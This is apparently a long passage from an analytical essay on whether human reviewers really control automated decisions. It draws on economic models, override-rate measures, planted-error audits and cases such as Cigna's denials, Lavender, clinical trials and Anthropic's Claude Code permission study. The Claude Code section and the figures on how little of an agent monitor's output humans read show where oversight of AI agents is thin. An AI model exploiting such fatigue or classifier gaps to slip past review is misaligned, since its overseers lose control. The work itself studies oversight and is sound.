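She may have kept more control than this suggests. Perhaps she first checks whether the scan is blurred or the patient has had an operation that the software does not know about, and reads the scan herself if so. In that case, she judges whether the software is reliable for each patient, and the diagnosis can depend on her judgment. That is enough to put her in the left-hand column, even if she goes months without changing a result and fails Wagner's agency criterion. A colleague who trusts the software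 for the same reasons but skips the check belongs in the right-hand column.

The value of a person's check on an automated decision depends on how independent their judgment is of the system. Baum and Laux distinguish people who could have reached the same judgment without the system from people whose judgment the system has partly formed. They describe an intensive care clinician who has used an early-warning system for so long that she has absorbed its criteria for which patients are in danger. She keeps her control because she can still override the system. But if it misses a certain kind of patient, she may well miss them too.

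### A reviewer who sees only what the machine selects

A reviewer can have complete control over the cases she receives without being able to choose them. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) argues more generally that whoever controls which evidence or alternatives people see can shape a decision without having the right to approve it. According to Wagner (2019), a Facebook algorithm chose which complaints to pass to human moderators, partly by counting how many users had complained.

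Software can narrow what people review to a tiny share of the total. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports figures from the AI company Anthropic, whose automated monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts of its AI agents' work each week. After software filters and summarises the flags, people read about 50 of these transcripts, which is one in 2,000 of those flagged and at most about one in a million of all transcripts.

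Sterz and colleagues list preselection among the things that help a reviewer, because she can understand a few cases better than thousands. In their hiring example, a tool sets aside the applicants whom the AI has obviously assessed fairly, and a person reviews the rest. This works if the tool correctly identifies the fair assessments. If it also sets aside applicants who were assessed unfairly, the reviewer still understands the remaining cases better, but she never sees the applicants who most need her review.

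The arrangement therefore belongs in both columns. The cases that reach the reviewer go on the left, provided she really judges them, and the rest go on the right. How much this matters depends on what happens to the rest. If an agency automatically pays everyone the model does not flag, few of those people have reason to complain. But if it automatically refuses the clear failures and sends only borderline claims to an official, the people it refuses automatically get no human review.

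Someone further from the individual cases may be able to correct how the system selects cases for an official. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes several layers of oversight, in which some people correct single outputs and others watch for patterns over days or weeks and have the system redesigned or retrained. A person watching for patterns might notice that the model wrongly refuses seasonal workers' claims without ever sending them to an official. She could get this fixed for next year's claimants, but unless she can also reopen old claims, the workers already refused still have no human in the loop.

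## Why a person with the final say can stop deciding

An official can have the power to reverse a machine's decisions, enough time to read the file and a desire to do the job well, and still leave nearly all the decisions to the machine. This can happen even without laziness or automation bias. The example from Aghion and Tirole in the previous section took as given how often the boss knows enough to judge. In their full model, she chooses how much to find out, and a sensible boss finds out less as her subordinate improves.

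### When checking stops paying

Aghion and Tirole wrote about people in firms, and only half of their model applies when the subordinate is a machine. In the other half, the subordinate chooses how hard to work, and works less if the boss often interferes. Once trained, software produces the same output whether or not anyone checks it. Their conclusion that a firm does best to overload its managers somewhat therefore does not carry over. They argue that managers who are too busy to interfere encourage their subordinates to show initiative, but an agency that overloads its officials loses their attention without improving the software's output.

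For one claim in the invented benefit case, the model needs five quantities:

- B is the value to the official of the best decision on the claim.
- E is the probability that she learns enough to identify that decision herself. She chooses E by deciding how carefully to check.
- e is the probability that the machine has enough information to make a recommendation.
- α is alignment, the fraction of B that she gets on average if she accepts the recommendation. It is 1 if the machine always recommends what she would have chosen, and lower if their aims differ.
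- g(E) is the cost of checking, which rises faster and faster as she tries to be sure about more claims.

If the official is informed, she makes the best decision and gets B. If she is not, she accepts the machine's recommendation, if there is one, and gets αB on average. If neither knows enough, she gets nothing. Her expected payoff is therefore:

EB + (1 − E)eαB − g(E)

Suppose she checks a little more carefully. In the extra cases where she becomes informed, she gets B instead of the eαB that she would have got on average by relying on the machine. The gain per unit of E is B − eαB, and the cost is g′(E), the rate at which the cost of checking rises. She does best to keep checking until the two are equal:

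g′(E) = B(1 − eα)

The right-hand side is what she can still gain by looking into the decision herself. She gains less from this when the machine has better information and when its aims are closer to hers.

For a numerical example, let B = 1 and g(E) = E²/2. Then g′(E) = E, and the condition becomes E = 1 − eα. The table compares an older machine with a newer one.

| | Older machine | Newer machine |
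|---|---|---|
| Machine can make a recommendation (e) | 0.9 | 1 |
| Alignment (α) | 0.8 | 0.98 |
| Official is informed (E) | 28% | 2% |
| Official is informed if checking costs twice as much | 14% | 1% |
| Expected result, before the cost of checking | 0.80 | 0.98 |

Extra work has a similar effect to a higher cost. If the official must divide her attention among ten queues like the first, and the cost depends on her total effort, she is informed about only 2.8% of the claims in each. In another version of the model, a decision loses value while the boss investigates, so she investigates less when the decision is urgent. If the subordinate's aims are close enough to hers, she approves his proposal without checking.

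In the basic model, E never reaches zero because the first moment of checking adds almost no burden. In practice, just opening a file takes time. Adding 0.05E to the burden of checking lowers E from 28% to 23% with the older machine and from 2% to zero with the newer one.

### Better results with less authority

The official's real authority nearly disappears when the agency buys the newer machine, yet the expected result rises from about 0.80 to 0.98. Losing authority is therefore not in itself evidence of bad decisions. The older machine alone would achieve 0.72, so the official adds about 0.08, but she adds only 0.0004 to the newer machine's 0.98. Her contribution shrinks so much because she is informed less often and improves the result less, on average, when she is informed.

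Some improvements in the machine can leave claimants worse off, though. With a useless machine, the official would check every claim and the expected result would be 1. With a machine whose eα is 0.5, she would check until she was informed about half the claims, and the expected result would fall to 0.75. She would still be better off, because she values the effort she saves more than the accuracy she gives up, but the claimants would not share in that saving.

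B is also the value of a good decision to the official, not to the claimant. If she cares about a wrong decision only a quarter as much as in the example, then with the older machine she is informed in 7% of cases instead of 28%. The claimant's unpaid rent affects B only to the extent that the official cares about it or her employer makes her care.

*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models workers who choose whether to delegate a task to AI and how much effort to put into verifying the output. The workers are rational and have no automation bias, but access to AI can still make their work less valuable to the institution, because they weigh failures and effort differently than the institution does. A slight difference in two workers' ability to catch errors may lead one to verify the AI's work and the other to accept it unchecked.

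### What an override rate hides

A manager who judges officials by how often they override the machine faces the problem with Wagner's agency criterion: a good reviewer of an accurate machine rarely has reason to overrule it. The simplest version of Aghion and Tirole's model shows how far the rate can mislead. Suppose that only two possible decisions on a claim are worth considering. One is worth B to the official and the other is worth nothing, and α is the probability that the machine recommends the one she prefers. She overrides the machine when she is informed, the machine has made a recommendation and the recommendation is not her preferred decision. The share of claims in which this happens is:

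E × e × (1 − α)

With the older machine, the official is informed in 28% of cases and overrides the machine in 0.28 × 0.9 × 0.2, or about 5%, of cases. Suppose an exceptionally diligent colleague uses the newer machine and informs herself in every case. She overrides it in 1 × 1 × 0.02, or 2%, of cases. The manager would probably think the colleague was the rubber-stamper. If she checked only as much as was in her interest, she would override the machine in about four cases in 10,000.

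The override rate depends on both how often the machine is wrong and how often the person notices. By the official's standards, the older machine is wrong in 18% of cases and the newer one in 2%. The official with the older machine catches 28% of the wrong recommendations, while her diligent colleague catches them all. Dividing the override rate by the machine's error rate gives E, the share of wrong recommendations that the person catches. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on software security, recommends comparing the override rate with the error rate. It also recommends having reviewers record a judgment before they see the machine's, which would help separate real agreement from deference.

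The machine's error rate may be hard to find because unnoticed mistakes go unrecorded. The agency can solve this problem by slipping a known number of wrong recommendations into the queue, as in the test for an official who never overrules. Of 100 planted errors, the official with the older machine would catch about 28, and her diligent colleague would catch them all.

Aghion and Tirole point out another problem with counting overrulings. An employee who expects the boss to reject his favourite project may never propose it, so a powerful boss may have little to overrule. Software does not anticipate rejection in this way, but an agency could produce the same effect by retraining its model on officials' past reversals. Officials would then rarely need to override the model, because their judgment would already have shaped it.

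Planted cases can also give people a reason to check. If an employer rewards only correct final decisions, checking affects the reviewer's pay only when the machine is wrong. Keeping people vigilant therefore costs more as the machine becomes more reliable. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes research by Bastani and Cachon on this problem, which they call the human-AI contracting paradox. An organisation may even prefer a less reliable machine because it keeps staff engaged.

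Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* that this problem affects every payment rule based only on accuracy. Under simple rules, the payment needed to sustain a given level of effort rises at least in proportion to 1/p, where p is the machine's error rate. If the error rate falls from one in five to one in fifty, the minimum payment goes up tenfold. More complex rules can slow this growth, but the payment still rises without limit as the error rate approaches zero.

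Their solution is to make the machine's output deliberately wrong in a small share of tasks and pay people a bonus for correcting these errors. The incentive then depends on the bonus and the number of planted errors, however accurate the machine is otherwise. In the benefit example, if one in ten of the newer machine's recommendations were a planted error, and the official gained as much from catching one as from making a good decision on a real claim, E would rise from 2% to about 12%. The planted errors would have to resemble the machine's natural mistakes, or she could learn to spot them and accept everything else without checking.

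### Measuring what the human adds

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, propose a measure of the human's unique share in determining outcomes. It uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty from information theory. If X is the human's action and Y is the machine's output, the human's share is:

H(X|Y) / H(X)

H(X) is the uncertainty about what the human will do, and H(X|Y) is the uncertainty that remains once the machine's output is known. The share that remains, H(X|Y)/H(X), is 0 if the output determines her action and 1 if the output doesn't help predict it.

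Suppose the machine recommends refusing half of all claims, and the official departs from one in ten of its recommendations to refuse and one in ten of its recommendations to approve. Her share is then 47%. If she departs from only one in a hundred of each, it falls to 8%.

In Douer and Meyer's model, a rational person with the same goals as the machine has a share below 20% when the machine is more than twice as good as she is at telling the two kinds of case apart. If their goals differ widely, she relies less on the machine and her share rises, much as Aghion and Tirole's boss gains more from checking when alignment is lower. As long as timing doesn't matter, her share is the same whether she must approve each action or can only veto it, so Baum and Laux's gate and switch would give her the same share.

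*Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) tested these predictions on 60 students at Tel Aviv University. Each student played a factory inspector who judged from the height of a rectangle whether an item was defective. Defective items tended to have taller rectangles, but their heights overlapped with those of intact items. A red or green light showed a machine's classification of the same item. There were two machines, a strong one that classified 87% of items correctly and a weak one that classified 69% correctly. The experimenters also gave the students either strong or weak ability by changing how much the heights overlapped.

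| Student's ability | Machine's ability | Predicted human share | Measured human share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Weak | 69% | 77% |
| Weak | Strong | 12% | 46% |
| Strong | Weak | 87% | 85% |
| Strong | Strong | 47% | 60% |

The gap was largest when weak students worked with the strong machine. They kept nearly four times the predicted share, and would have done better by ignoring the rectangle and copying the light. A second experiment with 30 students produced almost the same share, 43%. When the experimenters made the strong machine call items defective much more readily than the students' rewards justified, the human share rose to 85%, compared with a predicted 73%.

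So people with a large share do not necessarily use it well. These students overestimated their own ability. They also had the rectangle in front of them on every trial, so the experiment does not test whether people stop looking when looking takes time or effort. And they found out immediately whether they were right, which a benefits official rarely does.

The measure also doesn't capture real authority. The official who studied all 4,000 files and always agreed with the machine had real authority, but her unique share of the outcomes would be zero. An official who reversed one decision in ten at random would score 47% in the example above, as much as someone who reversed the same number for good reasons. The measure shows how far a person's actions depart from what the machine's output predicts, but not whether those departures come from judgment. It is also an average, so it cannot show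 who decided a particular claim. Douer and Meyer later developed measures for single past events in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023).

### Who should have the final say

So far the human has had formal authority. In *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020) ask whether an organisation should give that authority to the human or to the AI. In their version of Aghion and Tirole's model, the organisation is the boss, the AI pursues the organisation's aims, and the human is an employee with her own preferences, such as a lorry driver who wants to route her trip through a friend's town.

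The human works harder to learn about the options when she has the final say, because she can then choose her favourite. If the AI has the final say, her knowledge matters only when the AI fails to find an answer. Suppose that the AI finds the organisation's best option 80% of the time, and that this option is worth 1 to the organisation while her favourite is worth 0.9. Suppose also that the AI's choice is worth half as much to her as her favourite. Under the same simple assumption as before about how much she dislikes effort, she learns about the options 60% of the time if she has the final say and 20% of the time if the AI does. The organisation's expected result is 0.86 with her in charge and about 0.84 with the AI in charge. If the AI found the best option more than 90% of the time, the organisation would do better to put the AI in charge, however hard the human worked.

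A mediocre AI can lead to worse results than no AI. In this example, if the AI is in charge and finds the best option half the time, the human halves her effort and the expected result is about 0.73. With no AI, she would make the maximum effort and the result would be 0.90. The AI improves on that only if it finds the best option more than about 89% of the time. Athey and colleagues conclude that an organisation might deliberately use an AI that is less reliable than it could be. It might also want an "antagonistic" AI, biased towards options the human dislikes, so that she works harder to avoid having to accept its recommendation.

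This gives an organisation a reason to leave the final say with a person, but only if that person cares about the outcome. The lorry driver studies the routes because she cares which one she takes. Having the final say does not create that motive in an official who gains nothing from getting her way on a stranger's claim.

### How far the models can be trusted

Real reviewers are not perfectly rational, and they can rely on a machine either less or more than the models predict. The weak students in Tel Aviv relied too little on a good machine. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, found in a fact-checking experiment that people gave AI predictions too little weight, mainly because they were overconfident in their own information. They also made less effort when the AI was confident, as Athey and colleagues would expect, but this had little effect on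 the quality of their information. By contrast, according to Big Think, recruiters with better AI followed it blindly in a field experiment that Dell'Acqua describes in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*. The models are therefore poor guides to how much a particular person will check. They are mainly useful for showing that people can stop checking without being biased or careless, so training that cured automation bias would not remove the incentive to stop.

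The calculations also assume that the effort of checking does not change as the machine improves. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on governing AI output, argues that it may rise because human inspectors are especially likely to miss rare errors. In that case, an official would have even less reason to check the newer machine than the example suggests.

Another assumption is that the official knows how well aligned the machine is. Suppose an update to the newer machine lowers α from 0.98 to 0.8 without her knowledge, and she keeps checking at the old rate. Over the next 4,000 claims, the machine makes 800 wrong recommendations. She catches about 16, which might be enough to make her suspicious, but by then about 784 have gone through. She has to check claims to discover that she should be checking more of them, and the machine's past reliability gave her a good reason to check only a few.

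The models also treat the official's knowledge as independent of the machine's mistakes. In Aghion and Tirole's model, she is as likely to be informed when the machine is wrong as when it is right. But if she reads the same file the machine processed, a forged payslip could lead both to the wrong answer. Suppose she is still informed in 28% of cases overall with the older machine, but in only 10% of those where its recommendation is wrong. She then corrects 1.8% of all claims instead of 5%. Moehring, who worked on the fact-checking experiment, told MIT IDE, a research centre on the digital economy, that people fail to allow for the overlap between their own information and the AI's. One remedy he suggests is to train AI systems to focus on information that people are not using.

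It also helps if people can tell in advance where a machine is likely to fail, as Knowledge at Wharton points out. Suppose the newer machine is always right on nine-tenths of claims but only 80% accurate on the rest, such as those from seasonal workers. Its overall accuracy is still 98%. An official who cannot tell the two groups apart checks 2% of all claims. If she can tell them apart, she skips the easy group and checks 20% of the difficult one, which is also 2% of all claims. She does the same amount of checking on average but corrects ten times as many mistakes.

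## When a human seems to decide but does not

Skeuomorphic humanity, the category in which a human appears to be in the loop but is not, can describe three arrangements. A machine can pass for a person, a person can be present but have no power to depart from a script, or a reviewer can have that power and never use it. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues explicitly include the first two. It is less clear whether passive reviewers belong, and most of the public controversy is about them.

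### The impostor, the clerk and the passive reviewer

Suppose an airline customer asks for a refund in a chat window, and "Sarah" replies that she has looked into the case and cannot offer one. If software wrote the reply and no employee took part in the decision, this is a clear case of skeuomorphic humanity. If a supervisor reads each refusal before it goes out, there is a human in the loop, but it is the supervisor and not the Sarah the customer imagines.

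Many machines that imitate people make no decisions about the person they are talking to. The 2019 article mentions robocalls that pretend to come from someone who needs a wire transfer, but the person who answers decides whether to send the money. The table is useful only for impostors that control an outcome, as Sarah does.

The motor-vehicle clerk who rejects an insurance card shown on a phone is a real person, but she cannot make exceptions. The driver sees a person and assumes that a good or sufficiently emotional argument might change her mind. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues regard her as an ornament on the system's interface. In a footnote, they add that Connecticut has since started accepting digital cards, which in their view made the system more forgiving but no more human. The clerk has no more discretion under the new rule than she had before.

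She clearly belongs in the same cell as chatbots, even though the decision came from a rule and there may have been no machine. The article discusses bureaucratic systems as well as technical ones, and she has no more influence over the outcome than she would if a computer had made the decision. This classification may no longer hold once she tells the driver that she cannot override the rule, because he is then no longer mistaken about her role, although the person behind him in the queue may be.

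Whether the passive reviewer belongs in this cell is disputed because she could change the decision. On the reading of "meaningful influence" adopted earlier, she belongs there only if good evidence would not lead her to use that power. The European guidance that the article cites requires a reviewer with "the authority and competence to change the decision", and oversight that is more than a token gesture. An organisation can demonstrate her authority with a job description, but only her conduct can show whether her oversight is a token gesture, and outsiders rarely see that conduct.

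The three arrangements also need different remedies. A label on the chat window would correct the airline customer's mistake, and the clerk would need permission to make exceptions. More permission would not help the passive reviewer, who may lack the time, information or incentive to check.

### Cigna's doctors

Cigna, an American health insurer, has been in court since 2023 over allegations that its doctors signed denials without reading the claims. Its PxDx ("procedure-to-diagnosis") system picked out claims that lacked the diagnosis codes required by the company's coverage policies or did not meet their other criteria. These claims went to doctors employed as medical directors for sign-off. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*, ProPublica reported that Cigna's doctors denied over 300,000 payment requests in two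 months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

At that rate, 300,000 denials would take about 100 hours of doctors' time. Because the rate is an average, the doctors may have reviewed some claims carefully, but not many. If reading a claim took only 30 seconds, they could have read at most one in 25.

Each side summarised its case in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing. The patients say Cigna promised that physicians would decide what was medically necessary, but denied claims in batches with only rubber-stamping. Cigna calls ProPublica's article misleading and the 1.2-second figure inaccurate. It says that its directors reviewed the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information, and that they could work efficiently because the policies already reflected the medical evidence. It also says that its letters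 explained the reasons for each denial and how to appeal, and that directors would reverse a denial on appeal if they received information showing that the treatment was necessary.

If Cigna is right, its doctors may still have resembled the motor-vehicle clerk, because a doctor has little to judge when a written policy determines which diagnoses justify a test. Most of the judgment would come on appeal, and only for patients who appealed. If the patients are right, the doctors were passive reviewers who could have examined each case but did not. Either way, a patient who took the signature to mean that a doctor had considered her particular condition would probably have been wrong.

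The judge dismissed the patients' claim for the unpaid benefits but allowed two others to proceed, one for breach of fiduciary duty and one under California's unfair competition law. The merits were still undecided in August 2026, when lawyers were questioning witnesses. The *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) would give the parties until March 2027 to finish the written arguments over whether the case can proceed as a class action. The court had planned the trial for November 2027.

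### Poland's job centres and Israel's target lists

From 2014, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could get. A clerk asked the questions, entered the answers and could change the resulting profile. Clerks did so in only 0.58% of cases, according to *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (2015), a study by Niklas, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Szymielewicz for the Panoptykon Foundation, a digital rights group. Their reasons for leaving the profile unchanged included lack of time, fear of their supervisors and a belief that the computer was objective.

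The clerks' reasons for accepting the profiles are better evidence of rubber-stamping than the low override rate, because someone who is short of time and afraid to disagree will probably accept a wrong profile as readily as a right one. But like the Australian assessors, the clerks may have had some influence earlier in the process, through how they asked the questions and recorded the answers.

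Poland's labour ministry defended profiling as a way to tailor help to each person and spend public money efficiently. In 2018 the Constitutional Tribunal objected that the rules on what data to collect were in a ministerial regulation rather than a statute. The government abolished the system in 2019.

The reports about Israel's targeting in Gaza are much graver and harder to check. In *'Lavender'* (2024), an investigation for +972 Magazine and Local Call, Yuval Abraham interviewed six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers. They described a system that had marked tens of thousands of Palestinians as suspected militants. Officers said they spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm that the target was a man, although they knew the system was wrong about 10% of the time.

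The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify militants or predict whether a person was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources and said its rules required analysts to examine each target independently. The two accounts contradict each other, and outsiders cannot inspect the approvals.

If the officers' account is accurate, they could influence some cases by rejecting a target who turned out to be a woman. But their check did almost nothing to establish whether a man was a militant. It would never catch a male civilian whom the system had wrongly marked, so he could be killed without any human having judged whether he was a militant.

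Field reports like these include speeds and override rates but rarely show which decisions were wrong. Sometimes people don't agree on the right answer. In hiring, for example, the company that built a system and the person overseeing it may disagree about what is fair. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), which gives this example, concludes that expert testimony is currently the only viable way to prove that automation bias has occurred. Experimenters can avoid the problem of uncertain answers by using cases where the right answer is known.

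### Doctors with a failing machine

*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) tested whether doctors notice when an AI system stops working. 48 physicians, including 18 final-year medical students, classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with advice from an AI. The researchers told them that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, then made its advice steadily worse. It was right about nine of the first ten sounds, six of the next ten, five of the ten after that and none of the last ten. In the last block, the researchers also paired each sound with an image from a different recording, as an extra clue that something was wrong.

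The participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Afterwards, only six of the 48 mentioned that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 18 said they had noticed a decline.

Half of the participants had to classify each sound themselves before they saw the AI's advice, and could then revise their answer. This technique, called cognitive forcing, is supposed to stop people from anchoring on the machine's answer. It did not help, and in the last block this group scored 52%, compared with 65% for those who saw the advice first.

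The group's unaided first answers did not get significantly worse over the experiment, so the damage came from the revisions. In the last block, the AI always gave the wrong one of two possible answers, so it disagreed with a doctor only when the doctor was right. Every switch to the AI's answer turned a correct classification into a wrong one. The doctors' confidence in their first answers also fell sooner than their trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised accuracy led doctors to question their own judgment before they questioned the AI.

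Someone who simply copied the AI would have scored zero in the last block, but these participants rejected its wrong advice 58% of the time. They were taking a real part in the decisions, though they would have done better without the AI.

Schlicker and colleagues propose two possible standards for successful oversight. The human and the AI together should do better than the AI alone, or at least no worse than the human alone. In the first block, the participants did worse than the AI, which was 90% accurate. In the later blocks, they did better than the AI but worse than unaided doctors. The experiment is a limited guide to hospitals because the AI got worse unusually quickly, and the participants had no patient to examine and little information beyond the recording.

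Dratsch and colleagues' mammogram experiment found an even larger effect among beginners. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, the 27 radiologists first saw ten correct suggestions, which established the system's credibility, and then 40 more, 12 of them wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced readers' accuracy fell from about 80% to 20%. Very experienced readers were still more than twice as accurate. This suggests that an organisation should not give review jobs to its newest staff, although experience made no difference in the heart-sound trial.

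### Professionals who ignored good advice

Review can also fail when people pay too little attention to a machine. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment by the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service. In the first stage, 528 people in Italy and Germany played applicants. Each added up as many sets of numbers as they could in five minutes. Each also received a loan of 100 units that grew to 300, and chose how much of it to return.

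The researchers used these results to train two kinds of AI. The "generic" AI took gender and nationality into account, and favoured men and Germans. The "fair" AI left both out. Then 1,411 professionals from human resources and banking each chose between applicants in 12 pairs, with advice from one of the AIs or no advice. Their pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants performed. The researchers warned those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

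Even when the AI's recommendation of one applicant over the other was strongest, participants followed it only about 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. With the generic AI, the applicants bankers chose repaid an average of 110 units, compared with 120 for those the AI recommended. Participants without AI did about as well as random choice would have, and those with AI did no better. The 10-unit gap may overstate the AI's skill, because the researchers had trained it on the same pool of applicants.

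*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a conference paper by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues on the same experiment, describes this as algorithm aversion, a tendency to reject a machine's advice. It reports no automation bias, but the advice still had some effect. Without AI, participants favoured women. The fair AI removed this bias, while the generic AI turned it into a bias against women and led participants to discriminate against Italians. Participants gave the generic AI's advice as much weight as the fair AI's, despite the warning.

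Overseers in the study gave the same small amount of weight to advice from both AIs. This finding is easy to misread because two accurate summaries emphasise different parts of it. An early summary by the EU Policy Lab (2024), the part of the Joint Research Centre that ran the study, said that overseers "largely ignored AI advice". The EU Policy Lab's later *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) emphasised that they were as likely to follow one AI's advice as the other's.

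The experiment is evidence against assuming that real authority will make decisions fairer or more accurate. It is not an example of skeuomorphic humanity, because these professionals had real authority over nearly every choice. In follow-up interviews with 13 volunteers, participants said they would put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. They also complained that they never learned whether their choices had been right, which made it hard to judge when to trust the AI.

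### Approving an agent's requests

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, used to ask users for permission by default before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of these requests, most of which were probably safe. In an earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the company blamed "approval fatigue", in which people gradually stop paying close attention to what they approve.

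Anthropic used planted errors to find out whether people were paying attention. It hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command, which would not run. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session, but about 5% among testers who had already answered 50 or more requests.

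Anthropic gave the same commands to auto mode, in which a classifier (a program that sorts requests into safe and risky) decides what may run. The classifier blocked 937 of them, or 89.0%. The human testers caught only six of the 116 it missed, so requiring both the classifier and the tester to approve every command would have raised the share caught to 89.6%.

The company published these figures to justify making auto mode the default, so it had an interest in the result. The testers were also not working on their own code, so they had less to lose than a developer whose database is at risk. Having less to lose could explain some of the low catch rate, but not why testers caught less as sessions went on, since they had as little to lose at the start.

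Many users had already stopped reviewing. A quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that skips permission requests. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026), a study based partly on interviews with 14 experts, describes the same pattern more generally. As AI agents prove useful, the people in charge of them review their output less critically, lose track of what the agents have done and gradually hand over authority they never meant to give up.

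Auto mode became the default for new sessions on several of Anthropic's plans in August 2026. For ordinary commands, the change replaced often nominal human approval with openly automated decisions. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in one session, the program goes back to asking the user. The company still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

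### Reviewers who caught the errors

Child-welfare workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, answered calls reporting possible abuse or neglect and decided which reports to investigate, with the help of a risk score calculated from government records. For a time, a technical fault gave some families the wrong score. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores workers saw with those the software should have produced. Workers were less likely to follow the recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it.

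This is strong evidence because the fault was real and the workers did not know that anyone would study how they handled it. Their success probably depended on having the caller's account, which the score did not use, and being able to check the family's records themselves. When an alarming call came with a low score, they had reason to doubt the score. The doctors in the heart-sound trial had much less to compare with the AI's advice.

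Judges can also avoid some of the mistakes an algorithm would make alone. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) examined bail decisions in which an AI recommended either cash bail, which a defendant must pay to be released, or a signature bond, which requires only a signed promise. Judges agreed with the AI more often when they saw its recommendation. But they still made fewer false positives than the AI would have made alone, meaning that they less often required cash from people who would have caused no trouble on a signature bond. Across the range of relative weights the paper considers for false positives and false negatives, leaving the decision to the AI was never the better choice.

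Experienced users of Claude Code let the agent act without asking more often than beginners do, but they also interrupt it more often when something looks unusual, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*. In Baum and Laux's terms, they seem to act as a switch rather than a gate. Approving fewer individual actions could therefore go with better oversight, if these users notice the right things.

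### What separates working review from empty review

None of the obvious safeguards explains why some of these reviewers succeeded and others failed. The doctors had medical training and could replay each heart sound as often as they liked. The bankers were completely free to disagree with the AI. The difficulty of overriding a machine does not fully explain the difference either, because Allegheny's workers overrode wrong scores even though they needed a supervisor's approval, while fear of supervisors helped to keep Polish clerks from changing profiles.

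Whether the reviewer has evidence the machine did not use seems to matter more. Allegheny's workers had information from the call. By Cigna's own account, its directors had little more than the codes and policy that PxDx had already compared, and would see further evidence only if a patient appealed. An agency that wants its officials to catch a model's mistakes could let them phone claimants, or at least show them documents the model has not processed.

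Independent evidence is not enough if people have stopped looking at it. The testers in Anthropic's study could have seen that the command was dangerous just by reading it. How often a system asks for approval, and what it asks about, may partly explain their failure. Claude Code users reject only 3% of requests to run a command, but they reject 39% of the plans that the agent proposes before it starts work. They may reject a plan because they want something different, so the 39% does not measure how many dangerous plans they catch. It does show that the same people will push back on a question they consider worth their attention. One decision about a plan may therefore get more real review than fifty decisions about its steps.

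People who see one case at a time also can't easily notice that a machine is getting worse. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that hospitals and developers, who can follow results across many patients, should use monitoring tools to look for this. A doctor could then learn that the AI had started missing heart murmurs before another of its errors led her to change a correct answer.

An organisation cannot tell whether a reviewer adds anything from her speed and override rate alone. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis*, a medical review article, recommends recording the clinician's first decision, the AI's result and the final decision, then counting how often the clinician changes from incorrect to correct and from correct to incorrect. The heart-sound trial suggests that making people record a first decision will not improve their work, but an organisation can use the record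 to see where mistakes occur.

A reviewer's changes to the machine's output can be counted in the same way. Suppose a benefits official overrides the model in 40 out of 1,000 claims. If 30 of her changes correct a mistake and 10 introduce one, she has increased the number of correct decisions by 20. If 20 correct a mistake and 20 introduce one, she has real authority over the decisions but has not made them more accurate. If she overrides nothing and would also have confirmed 40 planted errors, her review is not a real check, and the letters to claimants should not say that she considered their claims.

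## When a human decides but seems absent

Suppose instead that the benefit agency wrongly tells the claimant in a letter that an automated system refused her claim, when an official read the file and made the decision. This is faux automation, in which a human is in the loop but does not appear to be. The writer Astra Taylor calls it "fauxtomation".

The engineers who design a machine and the people who train it do not count as humans in the loop, because they have no influence over the particular case. One example that Brennan-Marquez and colleagues give does not fit this rule. Amazon regularly sent recordings of people talking to Alexa, its voice assistant, to technicians who used them to improve the software. By the time a technician heard someone ask about the weather, Alexa had presumably answered. The technician could affect later answers but not that one, so no human was in the loop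 for that request.

### How much the hidden person does

Some hidden workers only check a sample of what a machine has done. Amazon's Just Walk Out lets shoppers leave a store without stopping at a till, while cameras, sensors and software work out what they took. In 2023 the news site The Information reported that, as of mid-2022, over 1,000 people in India had jobs that included labelling images and videos to train the system and double-checking some transactions. The story spread widely almost a year later, often as a claim that these people watched shoppers and rang up their purchases. Amazon (2024) called this untrue, saying that its staff labelled data and that software produced the receipts without anyone watching live video. The Information's *What’s Behind Headlines About Amazon’s 'Just Walk Out' Feature* also complained that others had distorted its reporting, but said Amazon had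 acknowledged that staff validated some transactions.

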